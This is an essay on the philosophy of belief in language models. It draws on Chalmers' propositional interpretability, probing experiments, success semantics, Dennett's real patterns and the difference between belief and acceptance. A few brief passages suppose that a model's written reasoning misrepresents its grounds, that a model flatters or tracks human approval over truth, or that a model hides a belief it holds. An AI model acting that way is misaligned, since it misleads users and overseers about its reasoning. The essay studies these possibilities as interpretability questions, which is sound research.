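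How much the missing evidence matters depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right role in producing behaviour. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them best makes sense of its behaviour, whatever its inner states are like. Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether language models have beliefs will be an easier question for representationalists to answer, because researchers have complete access to the models' inner workings.

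### From concepts to complete thoughts

Someone with that access would still need to find more than concepts. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. It could also be representing something as a goal, a fact or only a supposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore proposes a research programme aimed at propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition, such as that it is hot outside, with an attitude towards it, such as belief or desire.

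The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might list the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would achieve it, and the new goal of making that move. Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many others that follow from it.

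Current methods provide parts of a log of a model's beliefs. Researchers have edited models so that the models place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But asking an edited model about a tower in Rome doesn't bring up the Eiffel Tower, so the edit doesn't change a complete belief. Sparse autoencoders mostly reveal concepts rather than complete propositions. A model's written reasoning contains complete propositions, but it may misrepresent what led to the answer.

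Propositions are hard to find partly because a sum of concepts doesn't show which ones go together. If a layer holds the sum of the patterns for Greg, Italy, Anna and France, the sum is the same whether Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France or the other way round. Feng and colleagues (2024) addressed this with one probe for names, one for countries and one that detects which name goes with which country. They could then read the proposition that Greg lives in Italy from the network's activations, but only for texts about a small, artificial world.

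Desires are even harder to identify than beliefs. A researcher can label a sentence as true or false by checking the world, but that doesn't show whether a model wants the sentence to be true. Chalmers suggests that someone who desires an outcome will, by definition, tend to do what they believe will bring it about. Researchers can use this to infer desires, but only if they already know the beliefs.

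### Whether truth can explain success

Interpretationists often define belief and desire together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, describes believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the right. An observer can test these explanations by letting the mouse see someone move the cheese. If the mouse follows the cheese, the second explanation fails. The definitions depend on each other, but an experiment can still change the mouse's evidence about where the cheese is without changing what it wants.

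A circularity that is harder to avoid concerns what makes a belief true. In *Success Semantics* (1990), J. T. Whyte proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it helps cause will satisfy the desires that motivate them. Suppose Nina wants milk, and a state in her head, S, helps cause her to cycle to the village shop, which opens at irregular hours. Her trip will succeed if the shop is open and nothing else goes wrong, so according to Whyte's proposal, S is the belief that the shop is open.

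Nina gets her milk, and someone explains that she succeeded because her belief was true. If a true belief is one whose success condition holds, this seems to mean only that she succeeded because the condition for her success held, which is no better than explaining that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep.

Whyte's definition covers more than one trip. S must also lead Nina to the shop when she wants bread, and perhaps lead her to tell a neighbour that he can post a parcel there. Someone could establish S's content from those cases and then use that content to explain how she got the milk. This avoids using one success both to define the belief and to show that it was true, but it doesn't explain why her actions succeed so often.

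William Ramsey, who had claimed together with Stich and Garon that distributed networks leave no room for belief, argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that theories should show what a state does as a representation, beyond what it does as a cause. The float in a toilet cistern sinks with the water and opens a valve. Its weight and the lever explain this whether or not we say that the float represents the water level. Similarly, Nina's nerves and muscles explain the ride, so it's unclear what the content of S adds.

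The philosopher Nicholas Shea's work suggests an answer. On his account, representations have relations to the world that a system can exploit, such as correlations, and take part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. Shea argues that many, but not all, explanations in cognitive science work this way.

Suppose Nina wants milk every evening, and the shop is open on 70 evenings out of 100. She can usually tell from her window whether its sign is lit, so S occurs on 90 per cent of the evenings when the shop is open and on 10 per cent of those when it is closed. She cycles there on 66 evenings and finds it open on 63 of them, or about 95 per cent. If S occurred just as often but at random, she would find the shop open on only 70 per cent of her trips.

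The higher rate depends on a correlation between S and the shop's opening hours. Someone could measure that correlation by checking her brain for S and checking whether the shop door is open, without recording whether she gets milk. Her nerves and muscles explain how she reaches the shop, but they don't explain on their own why she so often goes when it is open. A belief's relation to the world can therefore help explain success without meaning the same thing as success.

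The explanation is still slightly circular. S correlates even better with the sign being lit than with the shop being open. We say S represents the shop being open because that correlation explains how Nina gets milk, so we have used her success to choose between two contents. We therefore learn nothing new by finding that the chosen content helps explain her success. But we do learn something by finding that the correlation exists, how strong it is, and that she uses it. Similarly, police may define the culprit as whoever broke the window, but they still learn something when they find out that it was Tom.

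Harding applies the same idea to language models. The task has to be one that selection or learning has made a stable part of the system's behaviour, but a chat model has usually been trained first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. A state may correlate with both a sentence's truth and the likelihood that people will approve of it. The first correlation might explain why the model predicts encyclopaedias well, and the second why it gets high ratings. Researchers might then disagree about what the state represents even if they agree about every activation and answer.

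For Othello-GPT, there is less room for disagreement. Researchers obtained the board position from the record of the game. If they had defined the network's board as whichever position made its moves legal, it would be circular to explain those legal moves by saying that the network represents the board correctly. Because they obtained the position independently, they can predict that when the probe reads a disc incorrectly, the network will propose moves that are legal on the board the probe reads, even if they are illegal on the real one.

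### Counting the bits in a belief

Interpretationists can accept all these experiments and still deny that a belief has to be a particular inner state. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives the best argument for their view. He argued that a pattern is real if someone can describe the data more briefly by using it than by listing every item. On his view, beliefs are real because ascribing them lets us describe and predict behaviour concisely.

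Suppose people ask a travel assistant 1,000 yes-or-no questions that depend on which city is the capital of France, and half the answers are yes. One bit can record each answer, so a complete record needs 1,000 bits. The description "believes capital is Paris" has 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits each. If it correctly predicts all but 30 answers, adding a list of the exceptions completes the record. Ten bits can identify one question out of 1,000, so the list takes 300 bits and the whole description takes about 500.

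| Description | Bits for the description | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The belief, with 30 exceptions | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| The belief, with 100 exceptions | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

With 100 exceptions, this method would produce a record longer than the full list. A better code could still save some space, so the example doesn't give a fixed number of mistakes at which a belief disappears. The 200 bits also leave out knowledge the reader needs, namely French geography and what someone with this belief would do if they wanted to answer correctly. But the same knowledge can shorten the records of many other systems, so its full length doesn't have to be added to each one.

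The short description also predicts the answer to the next question, which a list of old answers can't do. It may predict other kinds of behaviour too, such as which airport the assistant chooses for a meeting with the French government. Dennett allows that two different belief ascriptions might fit the behaviour equally well, each with different exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct.

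This view explains why people could attribute beliefs successfully long before they knew anything about brains. It also allows systems with very different internal structures to share a belief. A detailed account of the weights could predict each system's answers, but it wouldn't show what the two systems have in common. Chalmers similarly defends explanations by propositional attitudes on the grounds that a purely algorithmic account may leave out generalisations and the reasons for an action.

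In 1981, Ned Block described a difficult case for interpretationism. He imagined a machine that contains a table with a sensible reply to every conversation up to a certain length. The machine never works anything out, but a short description in terms of beliefs could fit its replies as well as it fits a person's. Interpretationists must either say that this machine has beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour. No such table could exist in practice, but the case shows that two systems can behave alike without thinking alike.

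### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede also want researchers to begin with behaviour, but they don't claim that beliefs are behavioural patterns. They argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, a state described by the philosopher Michael Bratman. For example, an accountant may assume in a budget that sales will fall, even though she doesn't believe they will. She accepts the assumption because a shortage of money would be worse than a surplus.

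Acceptance can meet much the same conditions as belief, because it can guide what someone does, fit together with other assumptions and apply to many subjects. But the accountant will probably drop the assumption when nothing depends on the budget, whereas a belief should stay the same unless she gets new evidence. To tell acceptance from belief, one has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately.

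Friedman and Duede recommend studying models across different prompts, tools and conversation histories. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Their example from biology is an electric fish that changes its electrical signal when another fish comes near. Researchers learned which signals matter for hunting only after watching fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

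Geng and colleagues (2025), whom Friedman and Duede cite, studied language models in a similar way. They asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and let them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This helps predict what a model will do after a long conversation. But the models might have changed their beliefs, or only what they were willing to accept in that conversation. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report the result without mentioning beliefs.

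Their criticism applies more to how researchers have used probes than to probes themselves. Suppose a model is planning walks and has read that a footbridge is probably sound. It sends a single adult across but sends a party of schoolchildren another way. Researchers could use a probe to read its mark for "the bridge is sound" in both cases. The mark would look more like a belief if it stayed the same while the plan changed, and more like acceptance if it changed with the stakes. This test requires both the probe and a change of context. The choice of route alone can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because a cautious planner might avoid even a bridge it believes to be sound.

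### When the inner state adds something

The travel assistant's belief can also explain more than the answers that led someone to ascribe it. An observer who ascribes the belief after a geography quiz can use it to explain the assistant's choice of airport, and to predict that the choice would change if the assistant learned that the capital had changed. But as with the flattering model, a good prediction need not identify a cause. The observer can't tell from the pattern of behaviour whether the assistant used its belief about the capital to choose the airport or simply found the cheapest flight.

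Dennett could answer that these possibilities lead to different behaviour when prices change. They often do, and an experimenter can then tell them apart without looking inside. But in a case like Clouseau's, where either of two beliefs would have led to the same conclusion, the experimenter still has to look at the process that produced it.

Some possible results would divide the two camps more clearly.

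| Result | Belief as an inner representation | Belief as a behavioural pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Two models behave alike everywhere, but one uses a single mark for a claim and the other uses thousands of unconnected rules | Only the first clearly has the belief | Both have it |
| A model's mark for a claim stays at "true" and guides its planning, but its answers and actions follow no useful pattern | It may believe the claim and hide or override it | It has no such belief |
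| No mark meets the four conditions, but ascribing a belief predicts behaviour in many new settings | The model probably lacks the belief | It has the belief |

The first result might be a disagreement about words. If the two models behaved alike in every possible setting, both camps would make the same predictions and differ only about which model to call a believer. In practice, thousands of separate rules will probably fail in some setting where a single mark would work, and researchers can look for such a case.

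Researchers could also measure whether the inner state adds anything to a behavioural description. Suppose they study a model in one set of contexts and write the best short description of what it does. In new contexts, they then read the model's truth marks before it acts. If the description alone mispredicts 30 of 1,000 new choices, and adding the marks reduces this to 10, the list of exceptions shrinks from 300 bits to 100. The marks are worth including if the rule for using them takes fewer than 200 bits to state. If they correct no errors, the behavioural description predicts the model's choices just as well without them.
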